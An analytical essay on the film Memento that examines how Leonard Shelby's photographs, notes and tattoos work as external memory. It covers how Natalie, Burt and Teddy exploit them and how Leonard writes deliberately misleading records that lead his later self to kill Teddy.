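# Leonard Shelby's Notes and Tattoos in Memento: How a Man Without New Memories Misleads His Later Self

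## The film, Leonard's amnesia and the order of events

*Memento* is a psychological thriller that Christopher Nolan wrote and directed from an idea by his brother Jonathan, who also turned it into a short story. It premiered in Venice on 5 September 2000 and opened in New York and Los Angeles the following March, according to TCM. Guy Pearce plays Leonard Shelby, a former insurance investigator who has been unable to form lasting new memories since a head injury. Leonard is hunting the man he believes raped and murdered his wife, and he tracks the hunt with Polaroid photographs, notes and tattoos.

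At the end of the film, Leonard hears that he killed the real attacker long ago and that his companion Teddy has been using him to kill other people. He then leaves himself misleading clues so that, once he has forgotten the conversation, he will believe Teddy is the attacker. The clues work, and two days later he shoots Teddy. Philosophers have written a good deal about the case because Leonard both plants the clues and is misled by them.

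### What is wrong with Leonard's memory

Leonard has anterograde amnesia, which means he cannot form lasting new memories after his injury. He still remembers his life before it, including his name, his old job and his marriage. In Salon's *Everything you wanted to know about "Memento"* (2001), the critic Andy Klein estimates that Leonard retains new memories for roughly fifteen minutes, and for less time when he is stressed or distracted.

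The characters keep calling this "short-term memory loss", which is a mistake, as the philosopher Andrew Kania (2009) points out in his *Introduction* to a book of essays on the film. Short-term memory lets a person hold the start of a sentence in mind until the end of it, and Leonard's works well. He can argue, drive and carry out a plan with several steps. But nothing passes from short-term memory into long-term memory, so he loses the episode when his attention breaks. A psychology handout from Villanova University quotes his explanation to a motel clerk: "If we talk for too long, I'll forget how we started".

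In this report, a *reset* is the point at which Leonard forgets what has happened since his last fresh start. An AI agent also goes through a reset when it begins again without its earlier conversation. A *record* is anything that someone makes to inform a person after a reset, such as a photograph, a note, a tattoo or a computer file. The *writer* is the earlier self who makes the record, and the *reader* is the later self who relies on it. Some effects of what Leonard has forgotten remain after a reset. If he has been running, he is still tired, and his moods also seem to carry over, as Kania (2009) notes in *Memento*, a separate survey chapter on the film. Leonard complains of feeling angry or guilty without knowing why.

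*Memento* is fairly realistic by the standards of films about amnesia. *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, a survey of the US population, found that 82.7% of respondents thought people with amnesia typically cannot recall their own name or identity. All 16 memory experts who answered the same question disagreed. The paper attributes the error to popular films and lists *Memento* as one of the few that come close to the truth.

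Specialists whom Walter asked about the film for *The Wildest Christopher Nolan Thriller on Streaming Nails a Real Neurological Condition* had some reservations about Leonard. Sallie Baxendale, a clinical neuropsychologist at University College London, confirmed that patients are unlikely to retain anything that happens after the damage for more than a few hours, and that most lose it sooner. Richard Allen, a psychologist at Leeds, thought that such pure amnesia in a man as capable as Leonard would be relatively rare, because most patients also have trouble with attention, language or other kinds of memory. Many need care around the clock. Baxendale thought a brief shot of a man sitting in a care institution showed a more typical outcome than Leonard driving around town.

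In the Harvard Gazette's *Reminders from Hollywood on memory, amnesia, personality* (2022), Kirk Daffner of Harvard Medical School praised the film for not repeating the Hollywood idea that a blow to the head often causes amnesia. The praise is puzzling because Leonard attributes his own amnesia to a blow to the head.

Nolan told Gore (2001), in *An Exclusive Interview with Christopher Nolan*, that he had not researched Leonard's condition too heavily and had no interest in medical reality. According to The Science and Entertainment Lab's *Cinematic Visions of Brain Injury, Amnesia, and the Art of Remembering*, he wanted an everyman whose photographs and notes would exaggerate what most people do to preserve their memories. The film is therefore poor evidence of how patients with amnesia usually live, though it is decent evidence of what it would be like to depend on records.

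### What happens, in order

The film shows its events out of order, and writers on it use scene labels that Kania adapts from Klein. The black-and-white scenes have numbers and the colour scenes have letters. In story order, they run from 1 to 21, then through a joining scene, 22/A, and then from B to V. Kania adds Ω for the killing of Teddy, which plays under the opening credits but is the last event in the story.

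As Leonard remembers it, two men break into his home some time before scene 1 and attack his wife, Catherine. He kills one of them, and the other knocks him down and escapes. The police believe there was only one attacker, so only Leonard is looking for the second, whom he knows as "John G". The film never explains where he got that name. A reader asked Klein (2001) about it in a page of letters, and Klein had no answer.

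In scenes 1 to 21, Leonard is in a room at the Discount Inn, talking on the telephone. He tells the caller about Sammy Jankis, who had the same kind of amnesia and whose insurance claim Leonard once investigated. Leonard had the claim turned down on the grounds that Sammy's problem was psychological and not physical. Sammy's wife, who was diabetic, took this to mean that Sammy was in some sense faking. She tested him by asking for her insulin injection several times in a row. He gave it every time, and the overdose killed her.

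While he talks, Leonard tattoos a fifth "fact" about the killer on his thigh, and changes it when the caller suggests that John G is a drug dealer. Then he uncovers an older tattoo warning him never to answer the phone, and asks who is speaking. The caller hangs up. Someone slides an envelope under the door. It contains a photograph of Leonard, covered in blood, smiling, and pointing at a bare patch on his chest.

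The caller is Teddy, whose full name is John Edward Gammell. He is a policeman, or used to be one. In scene 22 he persuades Leonard that a drug dealer, Jimmy Grantz, is John G, and sends him to a derelict building where Jimmy is expecting a deal. Leonard strangles Jimmy, photographs the body and starts putting on the dead man's clothes.

Scene A follows without a break. Leonard begins to suspect that he has killed the wrong man, and when Teddy turns up he confronts him. Teddy gives him an account of his own past:

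- Leonard has already found and killed the real John G, and Teddy took the photograph of him smiling just afterwards.
- Catherine survived the attack. She was the one with diabetes, and Leonard killed her with insulin.
- The story of Sammy Jankis is really a story about Leonard.

Teddy also wants the $200,000 in the boot of Jimmy's Jaguar. Leonard, furious, decides to make Teddy his next John G. He burns the photographs of Jimmy's body and of himself smiling, writes "Don't believe his lies" on his photograph of Teddy, and notes down Teddy's licence plate as if it were a clue to the murderer. Then he drives Jimmy's Jaguar to a tattoo parlour.

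By the time Leonard leaves the parlour (scene B), he has forgotten why he went. He finds a note in Jimmy's jacket about meeting at a bar, assumes it is meant for him, and goes. There he meets Jimmy's girlfriend, Natalie, who has seen a stranger arrive in Jimmy's car, wearing his clothes. She tests whether his amnesia is genuine by serving him a contaminated beer, then takes him home.

Dodd, the man for whom Jimmy was buying drugs, thinks Natalie has the missing money. In scene F she hides every pen in the house, insults Leonard and his wife until he hits her, and goes outside to wait. He searches frantically for something to write with, but by the time she comes back in he has forgotten the quarrel, and he believes her when she blames Dodd for her bruises. He agrees to get rid of Dodd, and on the second day he and Teddy run Dodd out of town. Teddy has meanwhile warned him not to trust Natalie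 and sent him to check in at the Discount Inn, where he already has a room and the clerk readily rents him a second one.

Natalie keeps her side of the bargain and looks up the licence plate number tattooed on Leonard's thigh. On the third day, in scene S, she hands him a copy of Teddy's driving licence and car registration. Leonard goes back to his room, works through his evidence and concludes that Teddy is John G (scene T). He drives Teddy to the building where he had killed Jimmy, and shoots him there. Kania puts the time from the first telephone call to the shooting at 48 hours in one chapter and about 36 in the other.

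### The order on screen

The film shows these events in a very different order. It opens with Ω, which runs in reverse, so a photograph fades to white, the blood creeps back and the bullet returns to the gun. The two strands then alternate in the order 1, V, 2, U, 3, T and so on, down to 21, B and finally 22/A. The black-and-white scenes are in chronological order and the colour scenes are in reverse order, so they converge on the scene in which Leonard kills Jimmy and turns on Teddy. The join is easy to miss because it happens as Leonard's Polaroid of Jimmy's body develops, with colour appearing first in the picture and then in the whole shot.

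Scene N shows how this affects the viewer. Leonard finds himself in a motel bathroom, assumes that the room is his, and takes a shower. A man comes in and they fight. Neither Leonard nor the audience knows who he is. The audience learns only in the next colour scene, M, which takes place earlier, that the room is Dodd's and that Leonard had been hiding there to surprise him. Christopher Nolan told Chuck Stephens of *Filmmaker Magazine* that he chose the structure to put the audience inside Leonard's head.

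The film's reversed scenes only partly reproduce Leonard's amnesia for the viewer. Leonard experiences events in chronological order and forgets each episode as it passes. The viewer can remember the scenes already shown, and often knows what Leonard is about to do before knowing why.

The film conceals what Leonard did by showing Scene A last, although it happens early in the story. For well over an hour and a half, the audience sees his photograph of Teddy, with its written warning, and knows no more than Leonard does about how the warning got there. When Teddy gives his account, many viewers don't believe him. Nolan told Stephens that he hadn't planned this reaction and was surprised by it. He thought it happened because viewers had been looking at the warning for the whole film. He said they kept trusting it even after the film had made it very clear that Leonard's visual memory is questionable.

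The order also affects how people judge Natalie. Kania observes that most first-time viewers find her cold and manipulative because they see her provoke Leonard before they learn that he has killed her boyfriend and put her in danger.

### What the film settles and what it leaves open

Klein's Salon article sensibly treats events before scene 1 as less certain than the rest. The audience sees everything from scene 1 onwards for itself and has no good reason to doubt it. It learns about earlier events from Teddy, who lies, or from the flashbacks of Leonard, who has brain damage. Klein remarks that Leonard's older memories may well be intact without being accurate.

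On that basis, the central facts are well established. Teddy steered Leonard into killing Jimmy. Leonard then deliberately made misleading records about Teddy, with no evidence that Teddy had attacked Leonard's wife. Later he read those records, believed them and killed Teddy. Kania goes slightly further and treats it as clear that neither Jimmy nor Teddy is the John G Leonard is looking for.

The film leaves parts of the earlier history unclear, including whether Catherine survived the attack, whether she had diabetes, and whether Sammy's story is Leonard's own. It also doesn't settle whether Leonard had already killed the real attacker, although the photograph of him smiling and covered in blood is some evidence that he had. The flashbacks don't resolve these questions. In one, Leonard injects his wife's thigh, and a moment later he is only pinching it. Another shows him lying in bed beside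 her with the words "I've done it" tattooed on his chest. He has never had that tattoo, so at least that image must be imagined.

Some later summaries are more definite than this. Walter treats it as revealed that Leonard is Sammy, and *Engaging with Film to Teach Students About Virtuous Outsourcing of Cognitive Tasks* accepts that Leonard avenged Catherine before the film begins. Either may be right. But after five viewings Klein could not find a version of the past that was fully consistent with the rules of Leonard's amnesia, and Kania thinks that incompatible readings fit the film equally well. The trick on Teddy does not depend on any of this, because Leonard heard the account and chose what his later self would read, whether or not the account was true.

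The film's promotional website, which Jonathan Nolan designed, is another possible source. Its invented press cuttings and medical reports describe Leonard's escape from a mental institution and refer to Catherine as dead. Klein found a psychiatric report there suggesting that Leonard thought she was still alive. Kania argues that none of this counts as part of the work, because a director's say-so does not by itself decide what kind of thing the work is. The tradition in which the director is working and what informed audiences take the work to be also matter. Christopher Nolan was making a mainstream narrative film, and audiences took it for one.

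## How Leonard's photographs, notes and tattoos work

Leonard calls his way of coping a system, and sometimes it works well. On the third day Natalie offers to trace a licence plate for him, and they arrange to meet later. He leaves her house, has lunch with Teddy and forgets about the meeting. Back at the Discount Inn he finds a note about it, goes to the restaurant and collects the papers she got for him.

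Leonard's system works in a cycle. When something happens that he will need to know later, he decides whether to record it and whether to use a photograph, a note or a tattoo. Then his memory resets, and he forgets both the event and making the record. Later he finds the record, interprets it and acts on it.

Leonard has to record facts quickly. BrainFacts' *Memento and Personal Identity* points out that he does this before they leave his working memory, the small store of what a person has in mind at a given moment. If he is too slow, he forgets both the facts and that there was anything to write down.

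He also has to find the record in time. The tattoo on his arm that reads "Never answer the phone" is permanent, legible and good advice. But it is under a bandage when the film starts, and he uncovers it only after telling a stranger on the phone most of what he knows about himself. He hangs up on the next call and asks Burt, the motel clerk, to hold the rest, but he answers again after someone slides a photograph of him covered in blood under the door. The tattoo doesn't include a reason for the order, so he has nothing to weigh against a persistent caller.

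### What each medium is for

Leonard chooses how to record information based on how important it is and how long it will stay true. Fernandez-Duque writes in the Villanova handout *Memento's lessons* that Leonard uses tattoos for important things that will not change and photographs for less important ones. Leonard himself calls writing on the body "a permanent way of keeping a note", a line included in Shmoop's *Memento Identity Quotes*.

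| Medium | Main use | Does he have it with him? | Can he change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned Polaroid | Recognising people, places and his car | Yes, in his pockets | He can add to the caption or cross it out, and he can burn the whole thing |
| Paper note | Appointments and errands | Yes, until he loses it | Easily |
| Wall map | Seeing how people and places connect | Only after he unpacks it in a room | Easily |
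| Police file | Evidence about the attack | Only when he can sit down and read it | He can remove pages, and some are missing |
| Tattoo | "Facts" about the killer and standing instructions | Always | He can add words but cannot easily remove them |

Some of Leonard's tattoos describe the killer as a white male called John or James, with a surname beginning with G. Many of the others are instructions to himself. Shmoop's list includes "buy film", "eat", "hide your weakness" and a reminder to photograph "house, car, friend, foe". Another tattoo reads "notes can be lost", which is why he has the tattoos.

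Each medium holds a limited amount. Hopkins observes in *‘Remember Leonard Shelby.’ Memento and the double life of memory* that Leonard can take only so many Polaroids, and can look through only so many while a stranger is standing in front of him. His skin has room for only the most central facts, and he has to rediscover those every few minutes. The police file is too long to reread each time his memory resets, so he has to summarise his conclusions and rely on the summary.

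Because a tattoo is permanent, Leonard is also tempted to treat what it says as settled. He changed Fact 5 from "access to drugs" to "drug dealer" because of what the man on the telephone told him. Kania's scene tables show Leonard checking the police file during the call, so he was not completely careless. But the finished tattoo looks just like the others, and he will read it for the rest of his life without knowing that an anonymous caller supplied the wording.

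Captions have a similar problem because Leonard can add to them without dating the additions. By the end of the story, the caption on Teddy's photograph is "Don't believe his lies. He is the one. Kill him", as quoted in Greatest Films' *Greatest Film Scenes*. It looks like a single judgment, but Leonard wrote the first sentence two days before the others.

### Leonard's case for facts over memory

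Over lunch on the third day, Teddy tells Leonard that he can't trust a man's life to his little notes and pictures. Leonard replies that memory is worse. He says any policeman knows that eyewitness testimony is unreliable, and that memory can change the shape of a room or the colour of a car. The police catch killers by collecting facts, making notes and drawing conclusions, he says, and he does the same. Smart's *Extended Memory, the Extended Mind, and the Nature of Technology-Mediated Memory Enhancement* quotes him as saying that memories are "irrelevant if you have the facts".

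Leonard is right that memory is unreliable. The psychologist Fernandez-Duque agrees that people reconstruct their memories, often distorting them in the process, and that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Leonard may be an example himself. He remembers pinching his wife's thigh, but after Teddy mentions insulin, he remembers holding a syringe. Teddy may have planted a false memory, or Leonard may have been hiding a true one from himself. His memory is unreliable in either case, whereas a written note would at least have kept the same words.

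But a note only preserves the words Leonard wrote. He bases every record on something he saw or heard and on the judgement he made about it in the few minutes before he forgot it. The caption on Natalie's photograph reads, in part, "She will help you out of pity", which is still only a guess about her motives. Photographs are harder to get wrong, but they also need someone to explain them. The picture of Leonard smiling and covered in blood shows that he was once in that state, but not whose blood it was.

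The comparison with the police also leaves out *provenance*, the information about who made a record, when, and on what evidence. A detective's notes normally include it, and if they are unclear, a colleague can ask the detective who wrote them. Leonard's notes mostly contain conclusions, and after a reset he can't ask the writer anything.

Fernandez-Duque calls this a failure of source memory, memory for how one came to know something. For example, Teddy urges Leonard to write himself a note not to trust Natalie. If Leonard relied on such a note later, he would not know that the warning came from Teddy, whom he also has reason to distrust.

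Hopkins counts this as one way ordinary memory does better than the system, because most people can remember both what they think and why. But he regards all of these differences as matters of degree. He has a point, since healthy people often forget their sources, and do so more often as they age. Still, an ordinary person who has forgotten where a belief came from can often recover some of the background, while Leonard can recover only what he wrote down.

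Leonard could have written down where his information came from. His amnesia doesn't prevent him from adding "Teddy says" to a caption, or "a man on the phone says" to a draft of Fact 5. He knows how to record doubt, because he added "or James" to Fact 3 in his own handwriting. He leaves out sources mainly because he doesn't think to include them, and partly because there is so little room.

Leonard explains in voice-over that he has learned to trust his own handwriting and to be wary of what other people write for him. This helps protect him against forgery, but not against notes he wrote when he was mistaken, when someone had lied to him, or when he meant to mislead himself, as he does in scene A. He also doesn't follow the rule consistently. He goes to Natalie's bar because of a note he did not write, on a coaster in a dead man's jacket.

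### What survives a reset without being written down

When Leonard and Teddy argue about "memory" over lunch, they mean the ability to recall events, but the philosopher John Sutton thinks the word covers much more. According to Kania's summary, Sutton (2009), in *The Feel of the World*, separates the many related processes that people lump together as memory. He argues that the film illustrates several of them in remarkable detail, and that theories of memory help viewers notice things in it they would otherwise miss. His subtitle mentions habits and "exograms", which are memory records kept outside the brain. Leonard needs both, and his boast that memory is irrelevant looks much weaker if habits count as memory.

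Leonard finds his records by habit. He built the system after his injury, so after each reset he doesn't remember building it. A note reminding him to check his pockets wouldn't help if he never checked the pocket it was in. Hopkins points out that, since the injury, Leonard has learned to search his pockets for Polaroids whenever he wants to know whether he has met someone before. Fernandez-Duque adds that he has learned to look in the drawer beside the bed. He learned these habits by repetition, though he calls them instinct, and several of his tattoos are instructions to learn this way.

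Leonard does not have to search for one of his tattoos, "Remember Sammy Jankis", because it is on his hand, where he keeps noticing it, often while he is in a bathroom. It prompts him to recall Sammy's story, which he still remembers from before his injury. The story, at least as he remembers it, reminds him what is wrong with him and why he must be organised.

In the story, Leonard also had Sammy tested for this kind of learning while working as an insurance investigator. Sammy handled a set of objects, some of which gave him an electric shock. A person with amnesia should be able to learn to avoid those objects without remembering the earlier shocks. Sammy never learned, and Leonard concluded that Sammy's problem was psychological rather than physical.

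The first part of that reasoning is sound. Fernandez-Duque lists Sammy's failure among the film's mistakes, arguing that a real patient with his condition should have learned to stay away. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* describes a famous case that supports this. The psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked an amnesic patient as he shook her hand. Later she was reluctant to shake his hand, although she had no specific memory of the pinprick.

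Leonard's conclusion is harder to defend. Fernandez-Duque objects that all mental processes depend on the brain, so psychological and physical problems can't be cleanly separated. Kania suggests a way to keep the distinction, which is that a blow to the head can disable a whole function, such as the ability to read, whereas repression has to select particular memories by their content. But Sammy's failure with the objects has nothing to do with painful subject matter. If anything, it suggests that he had lost a second function, which would make his case more physical than Leonard allowed.

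Feelings can also outlast the memory of what caused them. Sutton's article on memory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Descartes, who wondered why a tune that makes one man want to dance makes another want to cry. Descartes suggested that the second man had only ever heard that kind of dance music when something bad was happening to him. Sutton adds that such a man might simply find himself in tears when the music plays.

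The clearest evidence comes from *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (Feinstein, Duff and Tranel, 2010), a study of people with severe amnesia after damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming lasting memories. The study compared five patients with five healthy people, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*. The patients watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips on one day and happy clips on another. The sad clips included the funeral in *Steel Magnolias*, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*.

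Five to ten minutes after each set of clips, the researchers tested participants' memory. Healthy people recalled about 30 details, Medical Xpress' *Study* (2010) reports. According to National Geographic, that was six to eight times as many as the patients recalled. Some patients recalled nothing. The researchers also asked about emotions before the clips, right after them, after the memory test and again at about half an hour. The patients still felt the emotion after they had lost the memory. Sadness tended to last longer than happiness, and in two patients it did not fade during the experiment. One woman cried for several minutes at the sad clips and later remembered no details of them, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour.

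All five patients showed the effect, but five is a very small group. A later and larger study, *Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions*, had a similar result and included anger, which matters more for Leonard. Twenty patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows severe vitamin B1 deficiency, and 20 healthy people listened to stories designed to evoke anger, fear, sadness or happiness. Half an hour later, the patients had largely forgotten the stories, but they re-experienced the emotions no differently from the healthy group.

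So the film is plausible when it shows Leonard feeling angry or guilty without knowing why. But these studies cover about half an hour, which is long enough for a mood to outlast one or two of his resets. They don't show that his anger at Teddy in scene A could last until the shooting two days later, so he needs a record to carry it that far.

One patient in the Feinstein study said she could accept happy feelings without worrying about where they came from, but "when I'm feeling really sad, then I have to find out why". Her remark fits Leonard closely. Feinstein suspected that the sadness lasted because the patients couldn't explain it and so couldn't deal with it. Merel Kindt, who works on fear memories, told National Geographic that the team could easily have tested this by giving patients a reason for their sadness, and was disappointed that they hadn't. The test would have been useful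 for understanding Leonard, because Natalie gives him a false reason for a feeling he can't explain.

### How Natalie gets round the system

By the time Natalie picks a fight with Leonard, she has already tested his amnesia with the contaminated beer, so she knows roughly what he will forget. She wants Dodd to leave her alone, so she stops Leonard from recording the fight and then interprets it for him.

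Natalie first hides the pens. Leonard's camera can't record a conversation and tattooing takes too long, so without a pen he has no practical way to record the next few minutes before he forgets them. Then she insults him and his wife and tells him she is going to use him, which she can do openly because he will forget.

After Leonard hits Natalie, she walks out and leaves him alone. He knows what she has done, that she intends to exploit him, and that he must write this down. But he can keep it in mind only by concentrating on it, and searching the house for a pen takes concentration too. Fernandez-Duque identifies the search as the distraction that makes him forget.

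When Natalie comes back in, her face is still bruised from the quarrel and Leonard is still frantic. Both traces are genuine, but neither shows what caused it, and Natalie supplies an explanation. Shmoop's *Key quotes from Memento* includes her opening line, "I did exactly what you told me". She then claims that she went to Dodd and told him she had neither the money nor the drugs, and that he beat her up.

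Natalie's lie is clever because it explains everything Leonard can observe. In her version, Dodd caused the bruises, and Leonard is upset because a woman he tried to help has come home hurt. The lie also makes him partly to blame, since she says she was following his advice, and he can't remember whether he gave any. A Polaroid of her injuries would not have helped him, because it would have fitted her version as well as the true one.

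Leonard agrees to get rid of Dodd, and from then on his system serves Natalie's purposes. The next day, after he and Teddy have dealt with Dodd, Leonard no longer knows who Dodd is or why he went after him. He sensibly asks Natalie where the job came from, since she is the only person he knows of who can explain it, but she had lied to him about it.

If Leonard were like Claparède's patient, he might feel some reluctance at Natalie's door. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy for people with amnesia, reports that such patients can learn the emotional value of experiences and use it to make decisions. Leonard shows no sign of such learning with Natalie. He stays the night, and the next day he has a photograph of her with a caption about how she will help him.

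### The motel clerk and Teddy

Burt takes advantage of Leonard with a simpler plan than Natalie's. He rents Leonard room 304 while Leonard is still paying for room 21. When Leonard discovers this on the third day, Burt cheerfully admits it because he expects Leonard to forget the admission too. He advises Leonard to get a receipt in future. This is good advice, because a receipt would have a date and someone else's name on it, which most of Leonard's records lack.

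Besides getting Leonard to kill Jimmy, Teddy influences what Leonard records about him. When Leonard photographs him in the motel car park, Teddy tells him to write "Teddy" on the picture, saying he is working undercover. Teddy's full name is John Edward Gammell, and Leonard is looking for a man called John G. The caption would pass Leonard's handwriting test because he writes it himself, even though Teddy tells him what to write.

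Teddy can also change his story whenever he needs to, because Leonard can't compare one version with the next. Before Jimmy's death, Teddy says he is a policeman helping with the hunt. Shortly afterwards, at the tattoo parlour, he says he is an informer and warns Leonard about a bad cop who has been phoning him, though the caller was Teddy himself. This time the warning on Teddy's photograph protects Leonard, who reads it and climbs out of a back window.

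Later that day, the same warning leads Leonard to reject good advice. Minutes after Natalie tricks him about Dodd, he leaves her house and finds Teddy waiting in the car. Teddy tells him not to trust her. Teddy has his own reasons for saying so, but he is right. Leonard writes this on the back of Natalie's photograph, then reads the earlier warning not to believe Teddy and scribbles the new one out. The crossed-out line is still there when he later adds the caption about how she will help him, but nothing on the photograph explains why he wrote it or why he changed his mind, and he goes on trusting her.

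## How Leonard builds the false case against Teddy

Natalie, Burt and Teddy have to guess what Leonard will believe after a reset. Leonard understands his own system much better than they do, and in scene A he uses it to arrange a killing.

### What Teddy tells Leonard

After strangling Jimmy, Leonard drags him to the basement of the derelict building and thinks he hears Jimmy say "Sammy". This worries Leonard, because he can't see why the man who attacked his wife would know about Sammy Jankis. When Teddy drives up, Leonard pretends his memory has reset and asks whether they know each other. Teddy says no, and adds that he is a cop. Then Leonard hits him, and Teddy gives himself away by shouting "Lenny!" Shmoop treats this as the point where Leonard finally uses his condition to his advantage. A few minutes later, he uses it to mislead himself about Teddy.

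Teddy's explanation changes as he gives it. According to Filmsite's *Memento (2000)*, a long synopsis with much of the dialogue, he first insists that Jimmy was the attacker and that the drug money is a sideline, and he offers Leonard half. When this doesn't work, he asks what difference it makes whether Jimmy was the right man. He claims only later that the real John G has been dead for over a year. Teddy says that he was the policeman on the case, believed Leonard about the second attacker, and helped Leonard find and kill him. Leonard protests that he will know when it's done because it will be different. TV Tropes quotes the exchange in which Teddy replies that he had thought so too, and had been sure Leonard would remember.

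Teddy also tells Leonard that he has a dead wife to pine for and a sense of purpose, and that he would continue the hunt even if Teddy weren't there. In TCM's synopsis, Teddy then jokes that there are plenty of John Gs left to find, and that he is one himself. The joke leads to Teddy's death, because Leonard now knows that Teddy's name fits the description tattooed on his own arms.

Kania is right that Leonard tricks himself while knowing that Teddy is not the second attacker. In the voice-over, as Shmoop transcribes it, Leonard says, "You're a John G. So you can be my John G", and nobody would put it that way to a man he already believed to be guilty. The line doesn't support Filmsite's claim that Leonard comes to suspect Teddy of being the second attacker, and a few lines after making that claim, Filmsite also describes Leonard setting Teddy up.

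### What he burns, writes and copies

Leonard throws Teddy's keys into some long grass. According to Kania's scene table, while Teddy hunts for them, Leonard first writes "Don't believe his lies" on Teddy's photograph, then burns the photographs of himself and of Jimmy, and then writes a note for another tattoo. Next he photographs Jimmy's Jaguar, throws his gun into the boot on top of the cash, and drives off.

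A *false record* is one that its writer expects to give the reader a false belief, even if every word on it is accurate. Leonard's note for the tattooist is an example. It consists of the heading "Fact 6", the words "car license" and the number on Teddy's car, which Leonard copied from the car in front of him. He doesn't write that the murderer drove this car, but the tattoos headed Fact 1 to Fact 5 all describe the killer, so anyone who reads a sixth will take it to describe the killer too.

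Some viewers have wondered whether Leonard gets Teddy's license plate number right. He writes the letter I and the figure 1 identically, and Filmsite reads the mismatch between the plate and the tattoo as a sign of his confused state of mind. Klein told a reader who had noticed something similar that the plate and Teddy's registration both read SG13 7IU. He had also heard that the vehicle records computer tries look-alike characters when it finds no exact match. If so, the search would still lead to Teddy even if the tattooist made a mistake.

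Leonard burns two photographs that might have stopped his hunt. One shows him smiling and covered in blood, and the other shows the man he has just killed, believing him to be John G. If he found either one after his memory reset, he would at least have to ask why he was still looking.

Leonard doesn't get rid of all the evidence. He is still wearing Jimmy's suit, the money is in the boot, and the body is in the basement. Klein thinks Leonard empties his gun so that he will later believe he hasn't used it. That seems a strange precaution, since he killed Jimmy with his hands, without firing a shot.

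The warning on Teddy's photograph is partly reasonable, since Teddy lied to Leonard about Jimmy that same day and lies about who he is in the next scene. But Leonard writes it just after hearing what may be the most honest thing Teddy tells him in the film. Slate calls Teddy the most trustworthy character in it, because he uses Leonard but also tries to help him by revealing his past. That is generous, given that Teddy is a policeman who has just sent Leonard to kill a man for $200,000. Still, Teddy is the only other person who knows how Leonard has been choosing his victims, so only he could later tell Leonard that he has the wrong man. Because the warning doesn't specify a lie, Leonard will apply it to everything Teddy tells him, even if Teddy is telling him about such a mistake.

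The trick would probably fail if Leonard left out any part of it. If he only burned the photographs, he would go back to looking for a John G he couldn't identify. If he added the license plate number but not the warning not to believe Teddy, he might confront Teddy and listen to his answer. The warning alone would make him wary of Teddy but give him no reason to kill him. If he kept the photographs, he might notice that he seemed to have killed John G already, perhaps twice.

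### From the tattoo to the shooting

A tattooist copies the note onto Leonard's thigh, and Leonard soon forgets why he wanted the tattoo. Klein says that Leonard has turned himself into a time bomb, and that Natalie's later search of the vehicle records turns out "just as Leonard had planned".

Leonard chose Teddy as his victim but left to chance how he would trace the licence number, though a former investigator with that number tattooed on his thigh was likely to find some way. He had never met Natalie, and he finds her only because her note is in Jimmy's jacket. His reasons for taking Jimmy's suit and car had little to do with framing Teddy. When Teddy objects that someone will recognise the Jaguar, Leonard replies that he would rather people mistook him for a dead man than for a killer. Klein, in his answers to readers, points out that taking Jimmy's things makes Leonard more of a suspect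 than simply leaving would have done. Leonard also keeps the photograph of the Jaguar, and after his memory resets he assumes the car is his.

The warning helps the plan in a way Leonard could not have foreseen, because it leads him to cross out Teddy's advice not to trust Natalie. If he had left that advice on her photograph, he might not have let her trace the number.

But the warning doesn't keep Leonard away from Teddy. On the second day, when he has Dodd tied up in a closet and needs help, he calls Teddy because Teddy's is the only phone number he can find. He checks the photograph when Teddy arrives and lets him in anyway. Over lunch on the third day, according to TCM, Teddy warns him that someone may be setting him up. Leonard has set himself up, but he has forgotten doing it, and he has a note in his own handwriting that Teddy lies.

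That afternoon Natalie gives Leonard an envelope with copies of Teddy's driving licence and car registration, and directions to the derelict building. TCM's synopsis sets out what he does with them in his motel room:

1. He puts his Polaroids on the wall map, opens the envelope and finds the name John Edward Gammell.
2. He looks at Teddy's photograph, which has only the warning on it so far, and telephones Teddy to ask him over.
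3. While changing his shirt he sees that some of his tattoos match the licence, and he adds "He is the one" to the photograph.
4. In the mirror he reads the tattoo across his chest about John G raping and murdering his wife, and he adds "Kill him".

The search result correctly identifies John Edward Gammell as the owner of the car with that number, but it is no evidence that he was ever in Leonard's house. As the blog essay *Memento: The Philosophy of Fact 6* (2026) puts it, "Natalie verified a plate. She did not verify that Teddy deserved to die." The essay argues that an accurate detail in a false story is more dangerous than a plain lie. Leonard could challenge a lie, but when he checks the number and finds it is right, he becomes more confident in the story he has attached to it.

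The rest of the match is weak. Facts 1 to 4 would fit many men, and neither a driving licence nor a car registration can show that someone deals drugs. Only the licence plate number, which Leonard put on the list himself, identifies Teddy.

Natalie is not a neutral source either. By the time she offers to trace the number, she has told Leonard that she lost Jimmy and has named Teddy in connection with his death, and Klein mentions hints in the film that she is behind the killing of Teddy. Filmsite notes that the licence expires on 29 February 2001, a date that never existed, and that the postcode in Teddy's address doesn't exist either. These errors are more likely to be the film-makers' slips than signs that Natalie forged the papers, because the audience watches Leonard copy the number from Teddy's car, and the registration matches it. She may well have been glad to help, but she didn't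 invent the link between Teddy and the number.

At the derelict building, Leonard looks through his photographs again and reads the full caption on Teddy's. He puts a gun to Teddy's face and tells him to beg for forgiveness. Teddy protests that Leonard doesn't know what is going on and pleads with him to go down to the basement. Leonard left Jimmy's body there, and it is the best evidence Teddy could have shown him. Leonard shoots Teddy without checking the basement.

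### Why he doesn't simply shoot Teddy in scene A

Kania points out that Leonard had easier ways to kill Teddy. He could have shot him there and then, or written himself a note about what Teddy had really done, which Kania thinks might even have been more secure. Kania mentions this in passing and doesn't try to explain why Leonard did neither.

*The Philosophy of Fact 6* prefers the obvious explanation, which is anger. Anger explains why Leonard picks Teddy, but not why he picks such a slow method. He acts straight after Teddy has mocked his marriage, his memory and his hunt. He asks himself whether he lies to himself to be happy, and answers that in Teddy's case he will, which sounds more like spite than happiness. But he has a gun and Teddy is a few yards away looking for his keys, so he could shoot him immediately. He also knows that he will soon forget why he was angry.

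Teddy has already suggested another motive, that Leonard needs the hunt to give his life a purpose. Leonard seems to resent this. In the voice-over he asks whether Teddy thinks he just wants another puzzle to solve and another John G to look for, and then he sets himself a new puzzle with Teddy as the John G. On the way to the tattoo parlour he says he has to believe that his actions still have meaning even if he can't remember them, which fits Teddy's explanation.

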